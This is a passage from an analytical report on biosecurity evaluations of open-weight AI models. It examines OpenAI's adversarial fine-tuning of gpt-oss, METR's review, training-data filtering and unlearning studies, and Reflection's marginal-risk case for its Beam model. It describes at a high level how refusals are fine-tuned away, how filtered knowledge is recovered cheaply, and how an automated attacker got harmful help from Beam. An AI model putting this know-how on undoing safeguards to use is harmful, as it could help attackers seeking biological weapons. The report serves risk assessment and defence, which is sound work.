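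Much therefore depended on ProtocolQA, which has only 108 questions. Outside reviewers recommended that OpenAI stop using it to decide whether a model had reached High, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying the test gave a safety signal that the others did not. Without it, o3 would have scored above the expert reference on every test in the original set. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 again fell short of the experts, so the case no longer depended on a single test. But Wallace and colleagues used 52 of its questions, and with so few, a score near 36 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The expert reference was the 80th percentile of 12 scientists, or roughly the score of the third best.

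Whether a model beats the experts can also depend on which expert score it is compared with. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model OpenAI tried scored above the experts' 80th percentile of 63 per cent, but none reached the 80 per cent that the experts' most common answers would have scored. Outsiders can't tell how much either figure counted towards the decision.

Outsiders can learn something about o3 from other sources. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares OpenAI's report on o3 with reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three were among the most detailed available, but each included useful details missing from the others. Better evidence came from Active Site's laboratory trial, which was still under way when OpenAI released gpt-oss. The models available to its volunteers, including o3, gave them no dramatic advantage, which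 is some independent support for placing o3 below High. But the trial could not rule out that the models doubled the success rate, so this support is not strong enough for OpenAI's argument.

### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine the method before the release. They read an early draft, received private details of the training data and questioned OpenAI's researchers in a one-hour session. The three made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11.

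METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine, but METR's own summary table shows eight, presumably because METR counts one as only partly met. In METR's judgement, OpenAI carried out the other five urgent recommendations. It corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated models' performance and retested all the models. It also added training material on protocol errors and ran tests that separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability. These changes improved the evidence where the conclusion was most open to challenge.

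OpenAI partly met the request for clear criteria for calling a model High. It explained why it kept ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. While the thresholds stay secret, nobody outside the company can confirm that it set them in advance. METR suggests that companies could regularly update the public or outside reviewers on their concrete thresholds before running any test that uses them.

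OpenAI also limited what METR could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern the tests or the effort to bring out dangerous abilities, relate to catastrophic risk, and be possible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. This ruled out, for example, a trial with human volunteers or a large new collection of laboratory data. METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. The early results and transcripts METR saw came from o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had first tried the method on. METR checked the later work on gpt-oss by reading the published study.

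METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It says this did not change its conclusions. But at OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the early draft and the published study, because the company considers drafts confidential. Although the reference may have been harmless, it came from METR's discussion of the criteria for High, the part of the argument that outsiders most need to see. METR's review is good evidence that competent outsiders found the method reasonable and improved it, but it doesn't independently confirm that gpt-oss was below High.

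### Is the result an upper limit?

Wallace and colleagues tried to find the "ceiling" for misuse, and Tse and colleagues write that tests of this kind give tighter upper bounds than ordinary testing. These tests do give a better estimate of what an attacker could achieve, but OpenAI measured the best that one team managed with one set of methods by the summer of 2025. A better method might have brought out more capability.

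The researchers acknowledge that several other methods might have worked better. They gave the model only simple tools, and they mention that others have got better results with more elaborate software that tracks progress and divides up the work. They also suspect that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of the original training data, and an attacker could try to add it back with more of the kind of training that first gave the model its knowledge. The researchers did not try this directly, but they have indirect evidence that it would bring no quick gains (discussed in the section on data filtering).

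The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models either, so they compared an altered gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 as published. The lead of 3 to 5 points is more likely to overstate than understate what gpt-oss added. As a rough check, they also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently built on R1 with web browsing. But nobody measured how dangerous R1 could become with the same fine-tuning. A fine-tuned R1 might have scored well above o3, in which case releasing gpt-oss would have added little only because attackers already had access to a more dangerous model.

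Attackers may also have more resources than OpenAI assumed. A state weapons programme could spend more than seven figures and might have laboratory data that no AI company has. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, so OpenAI could reasonably leave states out when testing against it, but a claim that the model would not materially help anyone would have to cover states too.

Legitimate users could cause a similar problem by accident. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily and publishes the new weights. Someone who wanted to misuse that model would benefit from the start-up's money and expertise without having either. OpenAI told METR to treat this case as out of scope if the start-up had more resources than the imagined attacker. The case is plausible because companies have commercial reasons to make models better at biology, and letting others improve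 open models is much of the reason for releasing them. OpenAI has fine-tuned gpt-oss itself. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes models it trained to sort content according to a written policy, though these have nothing to do with biology.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's data, training, structure or tools. A developer can do that for its own new versions, but not for changes that other people make without telling it.

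### Whether OpenAI is better at this than a terrorist

OpenAI employs some of the world's most skilled people at this kind of training, and a terrorist group almost certainly does not. If OpenAI's specialists, with their best methods and ample computing power, could not make gpt-oss better than o3, it is hard to believe that a few amateurs could. Wallace and colleagues add that assembling some of the training data took more biological expertise than a novice is likely to have. Meeting the objections above may therefore seem to require OpenAI to rule out attackers who don't exist.

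This is a good reply for small groups working in 2025 with the methods of 2025, especially where success depends on general skill in training models, which is OpenAI's greatest strength. The reply is weaker where the model lacks biological knowledge. A group with two experienced virologists and their laboratory notebooks might train a model badly and still gain more than OpenAI did, because it would have better examples to train on than OpenAI, whose data contained little of this knowledge.

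The reply also compares OpenAI with a single group. Once the weights are public, thousands of people can work on them for years, most for purposes unrelated to biology, and an attacker can choose the best of what they publish. OpenAI's team was much more skilled than most of these people but had limited time before the release. Training methods also spread, so work that required a leading company's private software in 2025 may later require only free software and a rented computer.

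All this matters more because the safety margin was narrow. The altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, which was close to the threshold, so modestly better methods might have put gpt-oss over it. If the altered model had done far worse than any model near the threshold, OpenAI could have underestimated it considerably and still reached the right conclusion.

OpenAI could strengthen the argument by testing its own procedure. It could suppress a harmless but difficult skill in a model known to have it, then see whether a second team using the same methods could recover the skill. Kaur recommends this kind of positive control for other safety tests. If the team recovered nearly all the lost ability, failure to find a dangerous ability in the next model would be stronger evidence that the ability was absent. The control would still provide little evidence about skills that the model never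 had, which an attacker would have to teach it.

Progress on other models soon made the question less urgent for gpt-oss. OpenAI reported that Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, two open models released during its testing, were already competitive with the altered gpt-oss on biology tests, so an attacker had other models to start from. But progress also makes the argument harder to reuse. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's question tests. A developer whose altered model is better than o3 can't use o3 as the reference. It would need either a stronger reference model that is also convincingly below High, or direct evidence of how much its own model helps. Wallace and colleagues expected something like this and warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

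Wallace and colleagues also changed the wording of their conclusion slightly. In 2025 they wrote that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they wrote that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited. The evidence supports this claim about added harm better than it supports a claim about absolute harm.

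### Later releases

Few if any other developers appear to have published a comparable exercise in 2026. Meta instead compared its coding model with three other open models, found that it did no better in biology, and promised to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations. Comparing unaltered models can be useful, but the result will hold after attackers fine-tune them only if the extra training helps all the models about equally. It may not, because a knowledgeable model that often refuses to answer could improve more by losing its refusals than one that already answers nearly everything.

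In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good home computer. Its model card, reproduced on Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page, describes no adversarial fine-tuning but refers readers to a longer report for Meta's methods. Muse Glimmer scored 52.3 per cent on the pathogen test, compared with 59.6 per cent for the much larger Kimi K3. Meta argues that the model is unlikely to enable new threats because it is about as capable as others of its size and less capable than larger open models.

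The omission matters more because Muse Glimmer is small enough to run at home. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which limits who can alter them. A small model is much cheaper to alter, so more people can try. Meta's comparison also concerns the models' abilities before alteration, and a small model trained intensively on one subject might close some of the gap with a larger general one.

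Smaller companies would find the exercise harder to repeat convincingly. OpenAI could plausibly claim to be better at training models than any likely attacker, but a start-up releasing its first model can't say that about a rich company or a state, and perhaps not about the many hobbyists who specialise in altering open models. So its failure to make its model dangerous would be weaker evidence than OpenAI's, even if it followed the same steps. It could hire specialists or give the weights to an outside laboratory before release, but those testers would need full access, including permission to retrain the model, and enough time to try methods the developer had not thought of.

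## Removing dangerous knowledge from the weights

Fine-tuning tests estimate how much an attacker could get out of a model after its release. A developer can also try to reduce that amount, either by keeping hazardous biology out of the training data or by erasing it from the model before release. The developer then has to show that the model lacks the knowledge and that nobody can easily restore it.

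### Filtering, unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training text before training begins. For unlearning, the developer trains the model normally, then trains it further to disrupt how it processes hazardous text while trying to preserve how it processes other text. Tamper-resistant training adds simulated attacks to this later stage and adjusts the weights to make those attacks less effective.

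Methods for removing dangerous knowledge after training have a poor record. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. This is probably because the methods mostly hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Even harmless fine-tuning can uncover it. Circuit breaking, a leading method, quickly stopped working when the researchers trained models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology.

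As a compromise, some researchers have tried confining the hazardous knowledge to a small set of weights during training and deleting those weights before release. The developer could then keep the complete model for trusted users.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and his co-authors, most of them from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch. The models had the same design and differed mainly in what the researchers left out of their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

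To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list the characteristic terms in 24,453 documents on sensitive biological subjects. A program then flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier on the documents flagged in the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless, so they removed only about 5 per cent of that stage's documents. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

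The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves. A model can score 46 per cent on the published test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

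O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't bring the knowledge back either.

This is good evidence that a model which never learned something is harder to make dangerous than one trained not to reveal it, but weaker evidence about models useful enough for someone to want to misuse. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50 per cent on the published WMDP-Bio test, only four points more than it is possible to score by always choosing the longest answer. They didn't train the models to hold a conversation, and they tested recall of facts, which is quite different from helping someone whose experiment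 has failed.

### Supplying the missing information

A filtered model can still use information missing from its training data if a user supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

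The researchers point out that an attacker who can find the right document could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. This is a fair reply for their own test, because they chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the summary in front of them. It is less convincing for a document that a novice can't follow. Explaining a difficult paper, or working out which of its steps went wrong, takes general reasoning and ordinary biology, which the filter doesn't remove. The experiment doesn't measure how much a filtered model would help with those tasks.

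### Follow-up studies, mostly on smaller models

No one appears to have published a replication of Deep Ignorance on a larger language model. This is a serious gap because gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in that experiment. The main language-model studies of 2026 used smaller models, which show too little dangerous ability to measure, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge instead of knowledge of hazardous biology.

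*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing whole documents from training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them, using models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing only words and phrases reduced medical ability more for the same loss in biology, and both methods had more effect on larger models. To predict medical text as well as the largest model filtered by words and phrases, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training computation, compared with about 1/30 for the largest model filtered by document.

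Those ratios describe how much the models failed to learn, but restoring the knowledge takes much less training than they suggest. Larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to catch up with an unfiltered model. Both filters were still harder to undo than the unlearning method. The finer filter took 13 times as many tokens to undo, while the document filter took only 1.5 times as many.

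In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering more durable. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting a sample of the medical documents they had filtered out. A model with about one billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with one trained on unfiltered data, compared with about 0.1 million for a model protected by filtering alone. The benefit grew with model size, but an attacker could still find 2 million tokens in a few hundred research papers.

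### Half the biology data in gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict the claim that filtering works. The company removed some hazardous material with filters it had built for an earlier model, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To measure the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They removed the refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better on biology tests, but the two scored about the same.

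Halving a dataset is very different from trying to remove all of it. If a developer drops half the documents at random, a fact that appears in only one document has an even chance of disappearing, but a fact that appears in ten has less than one chance in 1,000. If the developer instead keeps every document and shows it to the model half as often, no fact disappears. Most of what a model knows about standard laboratory methods presumably comes from many documents that repeat one another, so losing half of them may make little difference.

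Near-complete removal is harder for the filter to achieve. If it catches 99 per cent of the relevant documents, again at random, a fact that appears in ten of them has about a 10 per cent chance of surviving in at least one, and a fact that appears in 200 has an 87 per cent chance. The model may not learn a fact from one surviving mention, but the example shows why O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

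Twice as much biology data gave o4-mini no visible advantage, which Wallace and colleagues found reassuring because it suggests that an attacker may gain little by giving gpt-oss more of the same. That is reasonable for the halved datasets, but the result is weak evidence about material that the filters removed entirely, or about laboratory records that neither model saw. And if halving the data removed no knowledge, an attacker would have nothing to restore because gpt-oss already had that knowledge. The comparison is also loose, since the two models may differ in ways other than their biology data. Training a second gpt-oss on the full datasets would have been a cleaner test, but OpenAI didn't report doing so.

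### Models of genomes and proteins

Biological foundation models learn by predicting the next or missing letters in DNA or protein sequences rather than in ordinary text. Researchers use them to estimate what a mutation will do or to design new sequences, so they would be more useful to a skilled attacker than to a novice.

The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether further training could undo this exclusion. The researchers fine-tuned the version with 7 billion parameters on related viruses and held back one species. Within 50 steps, which took less than one hour on a single H100 chip, the model predicted the unseen species about as well as it predicted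 harmless DNA. Holding back a whole genus, a larger group of related species, made recovery much harder. In one virus family, 1,000 steps closed only part of the gap, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

The researchers also tested how well the model ranked the effects of mutations in viruses that infect people, on a scale where 0 means no relationship with laboratory results and 1 means perfect agreement. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164 in 28.9 hours of H100 time, which greatly narrowed the gap with an unfiltered protein model. A simple statistical method applied to the original model's internal activity scored 0.159 without any fine-tuning, so the exclusion had changed the model's output more than it had changed what an outsider could extract.

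A score of 0.16 is still low. Wei and colleagues call the correlation modest and say the model is not readily exploitable for harm. They also compared two quite different models, so the comparison can't show exactly what the exclusion achieved.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but had almost no effect on their performance with other proteins. Larger models lost more of their ability on viral tasks, and restoring it cost more. But even on the measure where recovery cost the most, fully restoring the largest model's performance took only 12 to 20 hours of H100 time, or $47 to $79.

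These results don't transfer directly to language models. Protein sequences are public and come in a standard form, so an attacker can easily assemble the training data, whereas useful text about producing a pathogen may be scarce and hard to recognise. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good data may become the main obstacle and might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Nobody has measured how good the data would have to be.

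### How the test affects the result

To measure how durable the removal is, researchers choose an ability, the level at which it counts as restored, the attacker's data, and a fine-tuning method. They then count the steps, tokens or dollars needed to reach that level. Results so far vary widely.

| Study | Model | What the developers left out | Result of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | Text related to biological threats | Resisted about 300 million tokens |
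| Glarou and Jaggi | Language, 1 billion | Medical text | Recovered after about 0.1 million tokens |
| Wei and colleagues | Genomes, 7 billion | Viruses of complex organisms | Most of the gap on mutations closed in 28.9 chip-hours |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins, 3 billion | All viral proteins and close relatives | Recovered in 12 to 20 chip-hours |

The two language-model results differ by a factor of about 3,000. Part of the difference is presumably due to the size of the models and the breadth of the subject, but the definition of recovery probably matters too. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical research articles as well as an unfiltered model did. A model can get better at that partly by learning their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about particular facts, which a model can't answer from style alone. Neither measure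 shows whether the model could help someone in a laboratory.

The format of the questions can change a test's result. When O'Brien and colleagues interfered directly with the models' internal activity, the filtered models did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but still did poorly when they couldn't compare the options. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for choosing answers. They also trained models on deliberately false biology, hoping to suppress the true facts, but the filtered models' scores often went up. A developer could therefore get a reassuring or a worrying result from the same weights, depending on which test it ran.

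An earlier defence, TAR, looked better in its first tests than in later ones. It is a tamper-resistant training method meant to withstand attempts to fine-tune a dangerous ability back into a model. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning attacks and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Another team reached similar conclusions. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their own tests also give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

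### The falling cost of an attack

Ten thousand training steps are not much of a barrier, because they cost little to run. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run on the Deep Ignorance model takes about ten hours on an H200 chip and costs roughly $50, if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues, who built the model, acknowledge that anyone able to carry out 100 steps can almost certainly carry out thousands.

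Larger models cost more to fine-tune, so the price for a leading open model could be much higher, but it will fall over time. Suppose that undoing a filter costs $10,000 in computing today, and that cheaper chips and better methods cut the cost by two-thirds each year (both figures are invented). After three years it would cost about $370. Expertise is also becoming less of an obstacle, because AI agents can do a growing share of the engineering for someone who can't do it alone. A developer that reports a cost of recovery should therefore say when it made the estimate and how long it expects the barrier to last.

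If one person restores the missing knowledge and publishes the resulting model, others can use it without repeating the work. An attacker also has no reason to restore a filtered model's knowledge if an equally capable unfiltered model is available.

### What filtering can add to the evidence

Filtering is most useful when the developer also trains a second version of the model on unfiltered data. In the gpt-oss study, nobody could tell why the biology training had added so little. An unfiltered version helps explain such a result because it shows testers what the model could have done with the missing data. If the two versions perform the same on the tests before any attack, the tests are too weak or the filter didn't work. A large developer is unlikely to train its most expensive model twice, but it could train pairs of small models of increasing size and check whether the filter's effect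 holds as the models grow.

Filtering also defends against the easiest attack, which is to strip out a model's refusals. If the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, removing its refusals gains an attacker little, and harmless fine-tuning is unlikely to restore the knowledge. A developer could fairly claim that filtering greatly reduces the dangerous information someone can get from the model's weights if they have neither suitable data for fine-tuning nor a copy with the knowledge restored.

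That is a narrower claim than "no meaningful help". Many participants in Active Site's trial got stuck on cell culture and molecular cloning, both routine in harmless research. A filter aimed at biological threats deliberately leaves this material in, and O'Brien and colleagues counted it a success that their models kept their knowledge of ordinary biology. Removing it too would make the model less useful to scientists, and helping them is one of the best reasons to publish it. In both of the 2026 language-model studies, even filters aimed only at medicine made the models somewhat worse at biology.

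A developer relying on filtering would therefore have to test how much the model still helps. It could give one group of volunteers the filtered model and another group an otherwise identical unfiltered one, let both search the web, and assign them the same harmless laboratory project. If the two groups did equally well, the filter would have removed facts that the volunteers could find elsewhere or didn't need.

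## Comparing a new model with those already released

Filtering a model's training data achieves little if an attacker can download an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data. If such a model is available, a developer can also defend a release by making the marginal claim, that its own model adds no meaningful help to what people can already get. Reflection made this claim when it published Beam in the autumn of 2026.

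### Where the argument came from

Two publications from 2024 shaped the argument for judging a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing technology. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues criticised many studies of open models for not assessing this risk. They proposed assessing it for each kind of misuse, taking existing defences into account. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same idea in a report on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended that the government monitor the risks. It also warned that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another.

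In 2024 the comparison was mainly with closed models and ordinary tools such as search engines. Reflection compared Beam with other open-weight models, a different standard because those models improve every few months. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

The argument works best when an existing model is at least as good as the new one at everything an attacker needs, costs no more to run and is no harder to alter. Releasing the new model then doesn't improve the attacker's best option. The developer only has to show that the existing model at least matches the new one in these ways, without knowing how dangerous either model is or how a test score translates into success in a laboratory.

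### What "Limited" means

Reflection judges its models under its Open Safety Framework. A model is "Limited" if it does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threats people face, "relative to comparable open-weight models". Reflection gave Beam this rating in all four areas it assessed, including biological weapons.

Beam's benchmark scores best support that decision. On three of the four question tests, at least one other open model scored higher than Beam, and on the pathogen test Beam led GLM-5.2 by only 0.3 percentage points. Even an attacker who picked the best open model for each subject would have gained almost nothing from Beam that these tests could detect.

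The definition is less demanding than it sounds, though. It sets no number for "material", and the choice of "comparable" models can determine the result in advance. If a developer compares its model only with others of about the same ability, it will find no large difference, however dangerous they all are. Reflection avoided the crudest version of this problem by naming 12 rivals, including some of the strongest. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, the company identifies comparable models while it is still planning a new one, which makes it harder to pick rivals that make the new model look safer after seeing the results.

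Outsiders may have had no chance to question Reflection's case for releasing Beam before the model came out. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reported on 6 October that the company would publish its safety results alongside the weights. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives the release date as 16 October, but the technical report containing that case is dated November.

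### No test of an altered Beam

Reflection's biological assessment describes no adversarial fine-tuning. This is surprising because the company recommends Beam as a base model for fine-tuning and worked with partners to support it. Reflection also doesn't report filtering hazardous biology out of the training data. It removed duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and plans to add filters for particular harms.

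Beam's refusals were tested thoroughly. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts at each of 50 biological scenarios. The attacker got harmful help in fewer than half of the scenarios. Two other firms spent 1,500 hours trying to make Beam misbehave, including on the subject of biological weapons. These tests are useful evidence about Beam as published, but not about a copy whose refusals someone has removed.

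Removing refusals could also change how Beam compares with its rivals. On BioTIER, Beam refused far more of the dangerous prompts than Kimi K3 did, so removing refusals may make a bigger difference to Beam. To support the marginal claim properly, Reflection would have had to compare Beam with a strong rival after fine-tuning both in the same way.

### Twenty novices and five hours

Reflection also ran a small trial to compare how much Beam and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, would help a novice. An outside firm recruited people with no more than an undergraduate education and no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3 at its highest reasoning setting, and participants knew the models only by aliases. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory, with help only from the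 model. Reflection chose this virus to test help with a known threat, since scientists have already reconstructed it and described it in the literature.

An expert marked the plans against 14 indicators of a workable protocol. Nemesys Insights, which also worked on Amazon's uplift criteria, had developed the indicators with influenza specialists. They counted for 80 per cent of the score, and progress through the stages counted for the rest.

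| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |

The highest Beam score can be calculated from the mean because only one Beam user scored any points. The Kimi user who scored 56 earned about 85 per cent of that group's points, and without that user the group's mean would have been about 1.1.

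Reflection takes the result as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam, though it acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant. Judging from the means, the three scores above zero were about 56, 10 and 4. If the models were equally useful and people were assigned to them at random, Kimi K3 would lead by at least this much about 24 per cent of the time. Reflection doesn't say whether it assigned people at random, or whether the expert who marked the plans knew which model each person had used.

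### Does neither model help?

Reflection concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't establish this, because every participant had a model. A group with only the internet might have scored zero ten times out of ten, or done as well as the Kimi group.

The scores put only a very loose limit on how large the uplift could be. One score above zero among ten people is compatible with a true rate from 0.3 to 45 per cent, and two among ten with a rate from 2.5 to 56 per cent. Even ten zeros would have left open a rate of up to 26 per cent, as calculated earlier.

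This evidence doesn't establish the marginal claim either. The share of novices who score anything could be anywhere from 42 percentage points lower with Beam than with Kimi K3 to 24 points higher. That is the 95 per cent interval from Newcombe's method, which Active Site's researchers used for their trial. A trial in which 17 of 20 people score zero gives too little information to rank the models.

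Reflection calls the score of 56 a significant outlier, and statistically it is. But a study of bioterrorism is meant to find unusual successes, because an attack needs only one capable person. Someone with no scientific background apparently earned more than half the available credit in five hours. That person might have been exceptionally able, known more than the recruiters thought, or got unusually good answers from Kimi K3. Reflection could have asked several more people to follow the same approach, or had the same person try a similar task without a model. Either would have been more informative than a group average.

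A good score wouldn't have shown that a plan would work. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and a plan could have scored well while lacking something essential, because Reflection left several key indicators out of the marking scheme to avoid helping an attacker. A zero after five hours also doesn't show what the same person could do in five weeks with the internet and several models to consult.

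Refusals may also explain some of the zeros. Reflection says only that the trial used a pre-launch checkpoint of Beam. It doesn't mention removing the model's refusals or report how often Beam declined to help. If that checkpoint refused most dangerous requests, the participants' low scores may be due to a safeguard that an attacker could remove.

The trial does support the narrower claim that most people with no technical education can't use either model, as tested, to produce within five hours a plan that an expert would give any credit. Across the two groups, three of 20 people scored above zero, which is compatible with a true rate between about 3 and 38 per cent. The trial also gave no sign that Beam was the more helpful model. It is weak evidence about novices as OpenAI defines them, who have a basic technical background, and even weaker evidence about trained biologists.

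Reflection acknowledges that the trial had a small sample, involved no laboratory work and covered only one virus, and says it used the trial as only one piece of evidence. It is also in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. The rating of Beam as Limited therefore depends mostly on the benchmarks, and it is plausible if it means that Beam added little to the open models already available. The assessment does not test the absolute claim that neither model gives material help.

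### Choosing the baseline

A determined attacker will presumably use the best model available, so the strongest open model seems the right comparison. Kimi K3 was a sensible choice because it led several of the biology tests and, according to Help Net Security, scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, where Beam scored 80.1. But a strong baseline makes it easier to support the claim that a new model adds little to what is already available. If Reflection had compared Beam with a typical open model, or with the weakest of the 12, it would have found a larger increase on several tests.

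For some attackers, the right comparison can be with a weaker model than the strongest one already released. The strongest model may need hardware that they can't afford, or skills they don't have. They may also choose a model because it is popular or easy to install, without knowing which one is best at virology. A new model that matches the strongest but costs much less to run can give these attackers help they didn't have before.

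This applies to Beam in particular, since Reflection advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computation than many models of its class. That figure is a rough estimate and, as Help Net Security explains, leaves out several costs of running a model. Beam's parameters would still fill about 250 gigabytes at four bits each, too much for an ordinary home computer, but someone renting a server could do more with the same money. Reflection concluded that Beam did not increase the "accessibility" of harmful activity, but the evidence it cites compares the models' answers and refusals and doesn't measure what an attacker would have to pay.

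Closed models complicate the choice further. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper, who also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, predicts that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. He thinks the developer of a closed model can make it very secure against consistent misuse by using every available safeguard. If he is right, attackers mostly can't use the abilities of a well-protected closed model, so the developer of an open model can't count those abilities as already available.

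A closed model belongs in the baseline if anyone can trick it into helping. Reflection includes such models in its definition of a "Critical" cyber risk, which a model reaches if it makes a decisive contribution that wouldn't have been possible with a released open model or with a frontier model "without robust mitigations". Applying the same test to biology would require evidence about how well each closed model's safeguards work, and the result could change whenever a company improves them. OpenAI avoided that uncertainty by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, but this assumed a level of access to o3 that attackers may not have had.

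A developer can also report results against more than one baseline. Anthropic's revised safety policy moves in this direction, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In its regular risk reports, the company is supposed to be candid when a model poses an absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Readers could then tell whether a small marginal effect means that the new model is harmless or that existing models are already dangerous.

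### A baseline that moves every few months

Open models have been catching up with closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* puts the lag at 6 to 12 months. Epoch's 2026 estimate is about four months. These figures use different measures, so they don't show exactly how much the gap has narrowed. The lag in biology may also differ from the lag in general ability.

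But biology doesn't seem to be an exception. Zhang notes that the altered gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months before gpt-oss, on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra, whose team tested several open-weight models, describes their capabilities as "quite comparable" to those of frontier models.

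If open models lag closed ones by four months, a closed model launched in January would have an open equivalent by about May. A developer that compared its model with the strongest open one in a trial as slow as Active Site's would probably have an outdated baseline by the time it finished. The new baseline would usually be higher, so the delay would make it easier to defend the claim that the model gives no meaningful help beyond what released models already give.

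Waiting can reduce the harm a release does, because the release changes much less if someone else has already published an equal model. A developer that publishes first makes the new ability available sooner. In Righetti's scenario, AI added about 12,000 expected deaths a year, so a release that brought that scenario forward by four months would add about 4,000, even if another developer were certain to publish an equal model at the end of that time. Righetti's estimate is very uncertain, but the example shows why a release is harder to defend when an equal model is only expected soon than when one is already public.

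If an open model gives more help than any other model attackers can get, its developer can't argue that attackers could already get as much help from another model. The developer has to show that the increase is small or that the resulting level of help is still harmless.

### Small steps that add up

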